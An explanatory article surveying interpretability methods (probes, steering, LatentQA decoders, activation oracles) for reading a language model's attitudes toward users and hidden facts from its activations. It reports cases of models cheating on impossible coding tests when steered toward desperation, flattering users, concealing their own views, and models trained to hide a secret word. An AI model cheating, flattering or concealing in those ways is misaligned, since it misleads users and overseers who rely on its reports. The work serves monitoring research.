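# Reading attitudes and stance from the internal activations of language models

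## What it means to read an attitude from a model's activations

Reading an attitude from a language model's activations means using the numbers the model computes while it processes text to infer how it treats a person or a question. Researchers might infer the model's impression of the user, the side it takes in a dispute, or the emotion that affects its next sentence. They borrowed the methods from work on more clear-cut properties. The probe, one of the oldest of these methods, was widely used between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Researchers used it to test whether a network's activations held information such as syntactic categories or sentence length, where there is a right answer to check against. There is no obvious right answer to whether a model is well or ill disposed toward the user, and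 the word "attitude" covers several things that a probe can easily mix up.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers typically thousands long. The vector then passes through many layers, often several dozen. The numbers at each layer for each token are the model's activations.

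In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, a layer adds to the vector and leaves what was already there in place. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the vector $h$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention part has made its addition. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector on its own. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since everything accumulates there, the vector at the last token of a message can carry traces of the whole conversation so far.

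Anyone reading activations has to choose a layer and a token, and the choice affects the reading. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They often compared the end of the user's message with the last token before the reply, and got different readings at the two positions.

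### Probes and directions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations differ between rude and polite messages. The researcher collects labelled messages, runs each through the model, saves the vector $h$ from one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{rude} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable, without changing the language model. This is a linear probe, and researchers test it by measuring how well it labels messages that were not used in the fitting.

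A simpler method skips the fitting. Average the activations of the rude messages, average those of the polite ones, and subtract. The result is a difference-of-means direction. Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers:

| Message | Activation | Score on (3, 1) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude 1 | (4, 1) | 13 | 3 |
| Rude 2 | (6, 3) | 21 | 3 |
| Polite 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
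| Polite 2 | (3, 2) | 11 | 1 |
| New message | (5, 4) | 19 | 1 |

The rude messages average (5, 2) and the polite ones (2, 1), so the direction is the difference, (3, 1). A message's score is three times its first number plus its second. The point halfway between the two averages scores 12, and using 12 as the threshold classifies all four labelled messages correctly.

Logistic regression on the same four messages gives a different direction. Within each class, the points spread out along a diagonal, and that spread has nothing to do with rudeness. The direction (1, −1) is unaffected by the spread and separates the classes more cleanly, so the regression moves toward it. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, a difference of means depends only on the two class centres, while a regression uses every example. The new message is very rude by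 the first direction but as polite as the polite examples by the second. Four examples are too few to determine which is right, and a space of thousands of dimensions has far more directions that fit the labels but disagree on other messages.

Even an accurate probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer consults. The usual next step is steering: add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

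$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

and watch the output. In the toy model, adding (3, 1) to the average polite activation gives exactly the average rude one. If the replies change in the expected way, and a random push of the same size does nothing, the direction has some causal influence. The push may still disturb several features at once. Reading and control can also come apart: *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations alongside a failure of mechanistic methods to correct the model's errors.

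If a model insults people when a researcher adds a direction to its activations, that shows the direction can produce insults. Researchers have to measure separately how strong the direction is in an ordinary conversation and whom the hostility concerns.

### How good is a reading?

Many studies score a probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.0. In the toy example, there are four ways to pair a rude message with a polite one. On the direction (3, 1), the rude message scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUC is 1.0. If the second polite message had scored 15, the rude message would have scored higher in three of the four pairs, for an AUC of 0.75.

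AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but misleading for anyone planning to use one as an alarm. If 10 conversations in 10,000 contain real hostility, a threshold that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise about 500 false alarms. A probe with this error rate can still have an AUC well above 0.9.

A high score may also come from the wording of the text alone, not from the model's internals. For example, a message that calls the assistant useless contains the word "useless", which a program can detect by counting words. Researchers can check for this by comparing the score with a text-only baseline, which is the score a classifier reaches on the same task from the words without the activations. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, trained word-counting classifiers alongside their probes for this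 reason. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, used a classifier built on surface features of the prompts. Its best probe reached 0.97, and the 17-point gap between the probe and that classifier is more informative than the score itself. The study also notes that a model that produces two different outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere, so it is unsurprising when a probe beats chance.

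Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, which included flattery as one of its tasks. They gave models forum posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong, added a hint of the user's own view, and labelled each case by whether the hint had changed the model's answer. One monitor used the internal states from the original run. Others used the same model's states on a copy of the exchange that had been paraphrased, pasted into a single message, or replayed under an added system prompt. The original states gave the best results in every setting, but by no more than 0.014 AUC over the best altered copy. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC was 0.96 for the original, 0.95 for the pasted copy and 0.88 for the paraphrase. Most of the signal therefore remained when the model only reread the transcript.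 The advantage of the original states could be larger where paraphrasing the input would have changed the model's behaviour, and those cases are probably closer to what people hope activations will reveal.

A reading that the text alone would support can still be true, but the activations weren't needed to reach it. For someone worried about what a reply conceals, the relevant measure is how much the activations add beyond a text-only baseline. The same applies to LatentQA decoders, which are second models that answer questions about activations in words.

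### One rude user, seven targets

A model draws up a monthly budget for a user who takes home 3,000 dollars, but the items add up to 3,200. The user writes back: "Useless. It doesn't even add up. Every spare dollar goes to my student loan, not savings. Do it again, and try thinking this time." In a courteous reply, the model apologises for the error, gives a corrected budget, and mentions in passing that a small emergency fund is wise.

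A researcher runs a probe labelled "hostility" over this exchange and it scores high. At least seven things could have raised the score.

| Target | In this exchange | How a "hostility" probe could be reading it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | The first budget was wrong | Rude messages in the training set mostly follow mistakes |
| A fact about the user | Has a student loan and little to spare | Rude messages in the training set come mostly from people short of money |
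| An impression of the user's character | Cold, demanding | The training labels sorted unfriendly people from friendly ones |
| The emotion the user expresses | Contempt, exasperation | The probe tracks angry wording |
| The model's position on an issue | Savings should come before extra loan payments | The probe tracks disagreement |
| The emotion concept shaping the model's next words | Calm, or an irritation that the courtesy covers | The probe tracks the tone of the coming reply |
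| A disposition toward this user | Unfavourable, or none at all | This is the reading that the label promises |

A calculator can show whether the budget was wrong, and the user could confirm the loan. We have no such check for the other five, which are also the ones people confuse with each other.

Character and emotion are hard to distinguish because rude people and angry people write alike. Deas and McKeown describe impressions with two scales from social psychology: warmth, meaning how friendly someone's intentions seem, and competence. They had models write messages as users with given traits. For an understanding and motivated user, Llama-3.1 (8B) wrote a polite request for first steps in making a budget. For a double-faced and dominating user, it wrote a complaint from a paying customer who expects immediate and perfect answers. The messages differ in the character they suggest, but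 also in mood, topic and how the writer treats the assistant, so a probe that distinguished them could be relying on any of these differences. A message from a kind person having a terrible day would help test whether the probe detects character or mood.

The user's emotion and the emotion behind the reply are easier to separate. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as a complaint that the last response was unhelpful and a waste of time. They measured activation along emotion directions at the end of each message and again just before the reply. The two sets of measurements hardly correlated (r = 0.11), and activation along the "loving" direction rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood. They also found that the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly unrelated to those for the other party's emotion,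 and that the same directions applied to any two characters in a dialogue. A "hostile" direction that is active on the user's words therefore most likely represents the user's emotion, not the emotion behind the reply.

A model's disagreement with a user can look like dislike of the user. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and took each model's position to be the side it picked when forced to choose. They do not call this choice a belief. In a later conversation, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned the same way. A user might well feel disliked, but the criticism varied with whether the user and the model agreed on the question. The line about an emergency fund in the budget reply could be a small example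 of disagreement that looks like dislike.

The remaining row of the table is the model's disposition toward this user. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an open form of it, as part of a behaviour in which a model under attack loses its composure. The model either turns on the user with anger, sarcasm and insults or collapses into apology and self-deprecation, so a probe trained on the whole category would pool aggression with distress. A quieter disposition might never show in the model's tone, only in how carefully it works on the second budget or how charitably it reads an ambiguous request. A disposition toward the user should persist if the same user politely asks for a soup recipe ten minutes later, and be absent when a stranger asks for one. A single high score on a single rude message can't distinguish such a disposition from the other rows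 of the table.

Some published directions have this ambiguity. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 characters split into two groups. They instructed the model to produce hostile and non-hostile responses, then built a "hostility" direction by subtracting the average activation for the non-hostile responses from that for the hostile ones. Steering along this direction raised rated hostility from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, so it does produce hostile text. But statements telling a character that the other group threatened its safety or traditions also scored far higher on the direction than statements denying any threat. Abdurahman and colleagues interpret this as a link from threat to hostility, though a direction for conflict in general would give the same results. The hostility is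 also that of a character facing a rival group, which is quite different from an assistant's stance toward its user.

Labels for the user's messages are no more reliable. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared two ways of flagging hostile messages, a word list for insults and threats and an automated moderation signal, on the same 1.5 million user turns. Their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one set of labels would therefore differ from a probe trained on the other, even though researchers would give both the same name.

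### Why people want such readings

Much of the demand for reading attitudes from activations comes from replies that look fine but may hide an attitude. Agreement reads the same whether the user is right or the model has followed the user's hint, so flattery is hard to spot in a single answer. Models can also leave their opinions undisclosed. Pradhan and colleagues found that 85 per cent of replies that argued against the user's stated view never mentioned that the model had a view of its own, as judged by two other language models. An internal state can also change behaviour without showing in the wording. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude toward "desperate" on coding tasks with impossible tests, it cheated more often, and an example transcript had no visible sign of desperation. They suggest using such activation directions as live monitors. Hostility toward a user might also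 affect behaviour without being visible, though this experiment is only indirect evidence for that.

Asking a model about its attitude is easier than reading its activations, but it works poorly. Deas and McKeown asked three models for their impression of the person they were talking to. The models nearly always reported a favourable one, so their answers matched the intended warmth only about half the time, no better than guessing. When the question was about the author of a text instead of "me", the best model reached 81 per cent. Politeness to the person asking seems to make the answers less accurate. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own states with probe scores, found that one rating was unrelated to its corresponding probe score, and notes that either the rating or the probe could be at fault.

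"Attitude" here means a functional pattern in which some inputs reliably raise a quantity inside the model, and that quantity changes what the model writes or does. The word implies nothing about experience. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" in the same sense and state explicitly that the term does not imply subjective feeling. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologist Amit Goldenberg (2026) accepts that they make no claim about feeling but objects to the word "functional." Emotions in animals do particular jobs, and Goldenberg wants to know whether the patterns inside Claude do those jobs before anyone calls them functional. It is fair to ask the same of attitudes. If a direction's activation rises when users are rude, researchers should call it an attitude only after they have found out how it affects the model's treatment of those users.

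## How probes and trained decoders recover facts

Facts are easier to look for in activations than attitudes are, because researchers can check their findings against known answers. But many early results looked less impressive on closer inspection. Some methods had beaten only a weak baseline, and others recovered information that anyone could have got by reading the text. The results that have held up best involve facts that researchers trained into a model's weights and left out of the prompt.

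### Probes for correct answers

Take a multiple-choice science question. A researcher can append each candidate answer to the question, run each version through a model, and look for a consistent difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correctness Is a Direction* with only fifty labelled questions. They took the activation vector at the last token, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model, and scaled it to length 1. For each question they then subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the correct one:

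$$d_i = h(Q_i, A_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(Q_i, w_k)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the question, $A_i^{+}$ its correct answer and $w_1, \dots, w_K$ the wrong ones. The correctness direction is the average of the fifty differences. The method scores each new candidate by the dot product of its vector with that direction and picks the candidate with the highest score. This is the difference-of-means method, except that the subtraction is done within each question, which cancels much of the question's content.

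Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector for the question alone, without an answer. The fifty differences then agreed with one another far more closely, but the resulting direction was a poor guide for choosing answers. Its accuracy on Qwen-2.5-1.5B was 35 per cent, against 61 per cent for the direction built from wrong answers. It had captured the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong, so a direction can be very consistent across examples and still track something other than its label.

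Armstrong and colleagues reported that, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the direction scored 10 to 32 points higher than the models' own output probabilities across five models. On TruthfulQA, where confident answers are often wrong, it scored 72 to 81 per cent, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for the probabilities. They concluded that the activations contain more information about correctness than the model's behaviour reflects.

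That conclusion depends on a weak baseline. The model's "own answer" was the candidate whose wording had the highest probability after the question, and the model never saw the alternatives side by side, as it would in a multiple-choice exam. Fitting the direction also took fifty labelled questions, while the baseline used no labelled data. To show that activations hold knowledge the model doesn't express, researchers need to compare the answers read from them with the best answers the model can give.

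The fifty labelled examples behind the TruthfulQA result came from TruthfulQA itself, so the direction could reflect any difference between that test's true and false answers, including their style. A classifier trained on the words alone would show how much of the gain comes from wording.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions for different kinds of correctness. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal, in which case moving along one leaves the score on the other unchanged. The directions for ARC, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal, with most cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. The researchers took this to mean that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

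Some of their other results give a reason to doubt that the angles between directions are meaningful. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction raised the biology score by 20 points over the baseline, while the direction fitted to biology questions did not raise it at all. A direction that fails on its own test is probably mostly noise, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, noise is nearly orthogonal to any other direction. Any study that fits directions to a few dozen examples and interprets the angles between them runs the same risk. The near-right angle between the ARC and TruthfulQA directions is harder to dismiss, because both directions work on their own tests.

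The direction was also specific to the format of the fifty examples. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, choosing among five attempts with the ARC direction gave 35.3 per cent correct, slightly worse than the 36.0 per cent from the model's default answer. Perfect selection would have given 46.7 per cent.

Other recent studies of correctness used stronger baselines and found much smaller gains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with simple features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 points better than the strongest of these baselines, which is within the noise, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector that used the output raised its AUC on multiple-choice questions by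 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. On a second task, where the right answer depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. For one model, the identifier alone already gave an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

Numerical estimates have turned out better. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) describes linear models that estimate economic statistics from hidden states after training on a few dozen labelled examples. Their estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics. Part of the advantage may come from the labels, since a linear model can learn that regions with similar activations have similar economies. But the approach also worked without labelled data on the statistic being estimated, so that explanation is probably incomplete.

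According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, correctness is hard to probe for because it is a relation between the answer and the world, and the model need not represent that relation. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses or invents an answer, so the late activations that produce this behavior must encode which it will do. An attitude toward a user, if a model has one, would be more like refusal in this respect, and therefore a more promising target for a probe than correctness. But an attitude may not be visible in the output as a refusal is, which would make examples harder to label.

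### Training a decoder to answer questions

A probe predicts only the property that its training labels describe. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained one language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about the activations of another, the target. The decoder starts as a copy of the target, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their main experiments.

The main obstacle was training data, because nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions attached. Their way around it was to give the target an instruction, so that they knew something true about how it was going to behave. The procedure has five steps:

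1. OpenAI's o1-preview model writes a short dialogue. It contains a control prompt ("Imagine you are a pirate"), a stimulus, which is an ordinary user message such as a question about the colour of the sky, and a completion that follows the instruction.
2. The same model writes questions and answers about the control. One question might ask how the assistant will speak, with the answer "Like a pirate".
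3. The researchers run the dialogue through the target and save the activations of its tokens at layer 15.
4. For many of the examples they mask the control, meaning that they discard its tokens' activations and keep only those of the stimulus, with or without the completion.
5. They give the decoder a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question. At layer 0, the decoder's first, they replace the placeholders' activations with the saved ones, and then train the decoder to produce the answer.

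The activations of the control tokens still contain the embeddings of the instruction's words, so a decoder given them can learn to copy the instruction out. Masking these activations leaves the decoder with only those of the stimulus tokens, which come later in the prompt and have already received some information about the control through attention. The decoder could still use that information to reconstruct the instruction's wording, so masking makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out.

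Training adjusts a small set of added weights, $\theta$, to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \mathrm{Act}, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $\mathrm{Act}$ stands for the inserted activations, $q$ for the question and $a_t$ for the answer's tokens. The loss falls as the decoder assigns the correct answer a higher probability. The objective doesn't distinguish between an answer that comes from the target's processing and one that comes from a good guess about the text.

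Pan and colleagues chose the layers by trial. Reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0 gave the lowest loss on held-out questions, 1.013, compared with 1.165 when they read from layer 0. They reason that the middle layers have the richest representations of meaning, and that writing at the start leaves the decoder the most layers to process what it receives. The full dataset has 16,732 items. More than half pair a piece of information in the control with a question about it, and the rest give the target a goal or a persona.

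In a test of relation extraction, the target model reads a phrase containing a subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and the decoder has to name a related fact, such as the country's currency. Averaged over six relations, the decoder was right 70 per cent of the time. Linear probes trained for each relation were right 38 per cent of the time, and Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model, was right 32 per cent of the time. The probes did better than the decoder only at identifying the positions that athletes play.

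### What a text-only reader can do

A decoder built from Llama 3 already has the information that Italy uses the euro, so it needs only the word "Italy" from the activations to name the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in their critique, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

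One experiment compared the LatentQA decoder, which had the target model's activations, with an ordinary copy of the model that received only the original phrase and the question as text. On Llama 3.1, both averaged 0.64 over the six relations. On Ministral, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the decoder scored 0.61. If the task required access to the target's internals, the decoder should have scored higher.

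Equal scores don't show how the decoder gets its answers, so Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough information to recover the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. They then ran it on the relation-extraction phrases, which it had never seen, and had an ordinary Llama 3.1 answer from the imperfect reconstructions. This two-step method, called text inversion, averaged 0.64, the same as the decoder. Recovering the text from a single token's activation was much less reliable.

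The remaining possibility was that decoders can report what the target has learned when a test requires it. To find out, Li and colleagues wrote biographies and interviews for people who don't exist, and fine-tuned a target model on them. The decoder then had to give a person's country, favourite food, and four other attributes. They made three versions of this test, called PersonaQA. The averages over the six attributes for Llama 3.1 were:

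| Version | How names relate to attributes | Decoder | Text-only reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Attributes suit the name's apparent origin | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | Same attributes, assigned at random | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | Invented people with invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder does well only when a name is a good clue to the answer. Its lead over the text-only reader in the original version comes partly from the scoring, which counted only the first twenty tokens, because the text-only reader tends to ramble. Li and colleagues also had the decoder read a target trained on the shuffled facts. Its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was giving the stereotype that went with the name even though the target had learned something else.

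The fantasy version is an especially hard test because the decoder would have to produce invented words it had never seen. Li and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on the fantasy biographies too, using a larger set of people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. Its average rose to 0.24, close to the 0.25 of a linear probe. But the same decoder still averaged 0.27 when it read the activations of an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. With so few possible answers, lucky guesses account for some of both scores. Even so, the decoder did about as well whether or not the target had learned the facts, which is evidence against the idea that it was reporting the target's knowledge.

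Li and colleagues established that relation extraction can't distinguish a decoder that reads the target's knowledge from one that rereads the prompt. A better test needs a fact that the target has learned, that the prompt doesn't contain and that the decoder can't guess. They don't claim that decoders never read anything beyond the text, and their tests used 8-billion-parameter models and decoders trained on the LatentQA data alone.

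### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took up this challenge in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a LatentQA decoder with much broader training, intended to answer questions of kinds it has never practised. The prompt to the oracle states which layer the activations came from, and then has one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation vector, followed by a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each saved vector to the activation at its placeholder:

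$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the vector from the target, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ gives it the same length as $h_i$. Suppose $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20). The added vector is then (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). If $v_i$ were (0, 200), the result would be the same.

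This step, called norm-matching, lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, with no need to tune the scale. It also discards the vector's length, so the oracle couldn't detect a state's strength if a stronger state produced a longer vector in the same direction. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder activations outright, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

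The oracle's roughly one million training examples come from three sources. About 64,000 are LatentQA items about system prompts. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. The remaining 600,000 train the oracle directly in text inversion by giving it activations from a stretch of text and having it predict the words that came just before or just after. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares this task to the pre-training of language models, since it needs no hand-made labels and can grow with the supply of text.

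Training the oracle takes only about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. The oracle trains only on activations from the original model, but in the main tests it reads activations from fine-tuned copies of that model without further training.

### Facts stored only in the weights

The clearest tests use models with secrets. Other researchers had fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", and never states it. Karvonen and colleagues demanded the word from each copy, saved the activations as it declined, and asked the oracle for the secret word. They used similar set-ups for other hidden facts:

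| Hidden fact | Target model | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4%, best earlier interpretability method |
| Encoded instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52%, best earlier interpretability method |
| User's gender | Gemma-2-9B | 97% | about 50%, guessing |
| Invented biographies | Three open models | about 14% | about 5%, untrained copy of the model |

Of the four tests, the encoded instruction provides the weakest evidence. The target's prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, so a reader who recovered the string could decode it. The prompts for the other three tests don't contain the answer in any form.

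Of the facts recovered, the user's gender is the closest to an impression of the user. The target was trained on first-person questions whose answers always suited a user of one gender, and it learned to deny having any such information. When a user asked what gender the model had on file, the oracle identified it correctly 97.0 per cent of the time, or 99.5 per cent when it saw only the last ten tokens. However, the target learned this assumption in training and would apply it to any user. An impression formed during a conversation would depend on what the user wrote, so the text would contain clues to it.

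The biographies test follows Li and colleagues' shuffled version, with a hundred invented people and a prompt that gives only a name. The open models' oracles averaged about 14 per cent, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The comparison with an untrained copy doesn't settle how much of these low scores is guesswork. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading a model that had never seen the biographies, since an oracle that always guesses a popular sport will sometimes be right. The target models' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, which would limit what an oracle could recover.

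The secret word gives the firmest evidence because of a later experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The experiment used another kind of decoder, which learns to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it. This decoder was trained only on the original model. It then read three copies of that model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word, as they processed identical text, and it gave three different answers. Since the text and the decoder were the same each time, neither text inversion nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain the difference, which must have come from the copies' activations.

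Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could describe what fine-tuning had changed. They used models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the training had been about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general subject, such as finance. This matched the best existing method, which has to be tuned for each task.

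So the text-only objection doesn't apply to facts stored only in the weights, at least when the target model has a use for the fact at the moment of reading. The secret-word models need the word to give hints, and the researchers' prompt requires it. Researchers had also put each fact in the weights through training aimed at little else. They mixed in ordinary chat, up to 90 per cent of the data, to make the traces less obvious, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in many ways at once. A passing dislike of one user would probably leave a much fainter trace than a secret word that shapes every hint.

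The choice of token also makes a large difference. On the secret word, a decoder trained only on LatentQA data scored 4.4 per cent when it read the whole prompt and 21.6 per cent when it read only the token that opens the assistant's turn. Researchers can find the best token by trying several and checking the results against known answers, which someone auditing a model for an unknown secret doesn't have.

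### When oracles guess or miss

The oracle's answers sound equally confident whether or not they are based on anything. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on new tasks. In one task, the oracle had to predict the number the target model was about to give as its answer to an arithmetic problem. It kept giving 10 and 12, including for a problem whose answer was −8369.

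Another of their tests held the text fixed. They gave the target maths problems that were either complete or missing a measurement, and collected 54 short neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning about both kinds. If the oracle was reading the target's state over those phrases, it should have answered differently in the two cases. It gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified what was missing. The test doesn't show whether the activations over those phrases carried the difference, which a probe trained on the same activations would help to settle. With the secret-word models, by contrast, identical text did produce different answers.

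The oracle's own knowledge made the results hard to interpret when Jakkli and colleagues looked for censored facts. Qwen models have information about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but either refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle described what the target was leaving out, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training on question-answering had apparently loosened the censorship in its own weights, so it was supplying the facts itself.

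Jakkli and colleagues also found some signal beyond the text. They asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and about 10 per cent of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed every case that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 per cent remained. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later argued that such tests can give an oracle too few activations to read. On a similar task, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last token's activation. When it read the last fifty, it averaged 2.10, which was higher than the same model's score with the full text.

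Bauer and colleagues also blame the training data. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, and an oracle that has to answer them anyway learns to be vague or to guess. They replaced the LatentQA questions with ones about what a model goes on to write in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.24 to 0.31. With other changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers at once, the score reached 0.44, though invented details remained common.

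Repeating the question is an easy way to catch some of the guesses. On a secret-word test, a single answer from Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, a fifth of the cases remained, and 94.3 per cent of those were correct. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and the same kind of task. When the oracle had to write its answer freely, agreement among twenty answers worked best. If an auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, it's better to have the oracle score each one. Checking for agreement would not reveal a bias that the oracle repeats every time, like the 10s and 12s.

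Oracles can also miss concepts that are present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles made from fine-tuned models failed to name the concept that the fine-tuning had been about. The online summary of the study reports that an oracle made from the original model could still recover the concept from the same activations, and that a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracle. The failing oracle represented the concept but did not turn it into the right word, and it was usually confident in its wrong answer. If an oracle reports no hostility in a model's activations, it is therefore worth running a probe on the same activations before relying on that answer.

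## Probes trained on labelled prompts to read the model's impression of the user

Training a probe for a model's impression of the user requires labels, but researchers don't know that impression in advance, unlike a secret word they trained into the model. They have taken labels from the character they assigned to the writer of a message, the model's own description of the user, and the assumptions evident in its later replies. The meaning of a high probe score depends largely on which of these they chose.

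### Warmth and competence

The two scales that Deas and McKeown used come from the Stereotype Content Model, a social psychology theory of how people judge individuals and groups. Some independent evidence suggests that the scales suit language models. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, built directions for 385 traits from text that Qwen 2.5-7B wrote in character. Two broad axes, resembling social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variation. The traits also grouped together much as they do in human ratings of fictional characters (r = 0.77). However, these directions describe characters the model plays, not people who write to it.

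Deas and McKeown started from a dictionary of 131 warmth adjectives, such as "kind" and "unkind", and 104 competence adjectives, such as "brilliant" and "unintelligent". They had each model write sample messages to a chatbot from a user with one trait, or with one of each type. With the pairs in both orders and ten messages per description, that comes to

$$10 \times (2 \times 131 \times 104 + 131 + 104) = 274{,}830$$

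messages per model. The models were Llama-3.2 (1B), Llama-3.1 (8B) and OLMo-2 (7B), and each wrote its own set, because two observers can form different impressions of the same person. Each model then read its messages back without the descriptions. Deas and McKeown saved the activations inside the MLP at every layer and fitted logistic regressions to predict whether the assigned traits were warm or cold, competent or incompetent.

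They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of messages labelled warm that are warm) with recall $R$ (the share of warm messages the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Scores are multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100, and random guessing here would give about 50. The best probes scored between 75 and 90 for warmth and between 75 and 85 for competence. Scores peaked around the middle of each model or earlier, and at most layers the probes scored higher than a classifier that counted words.

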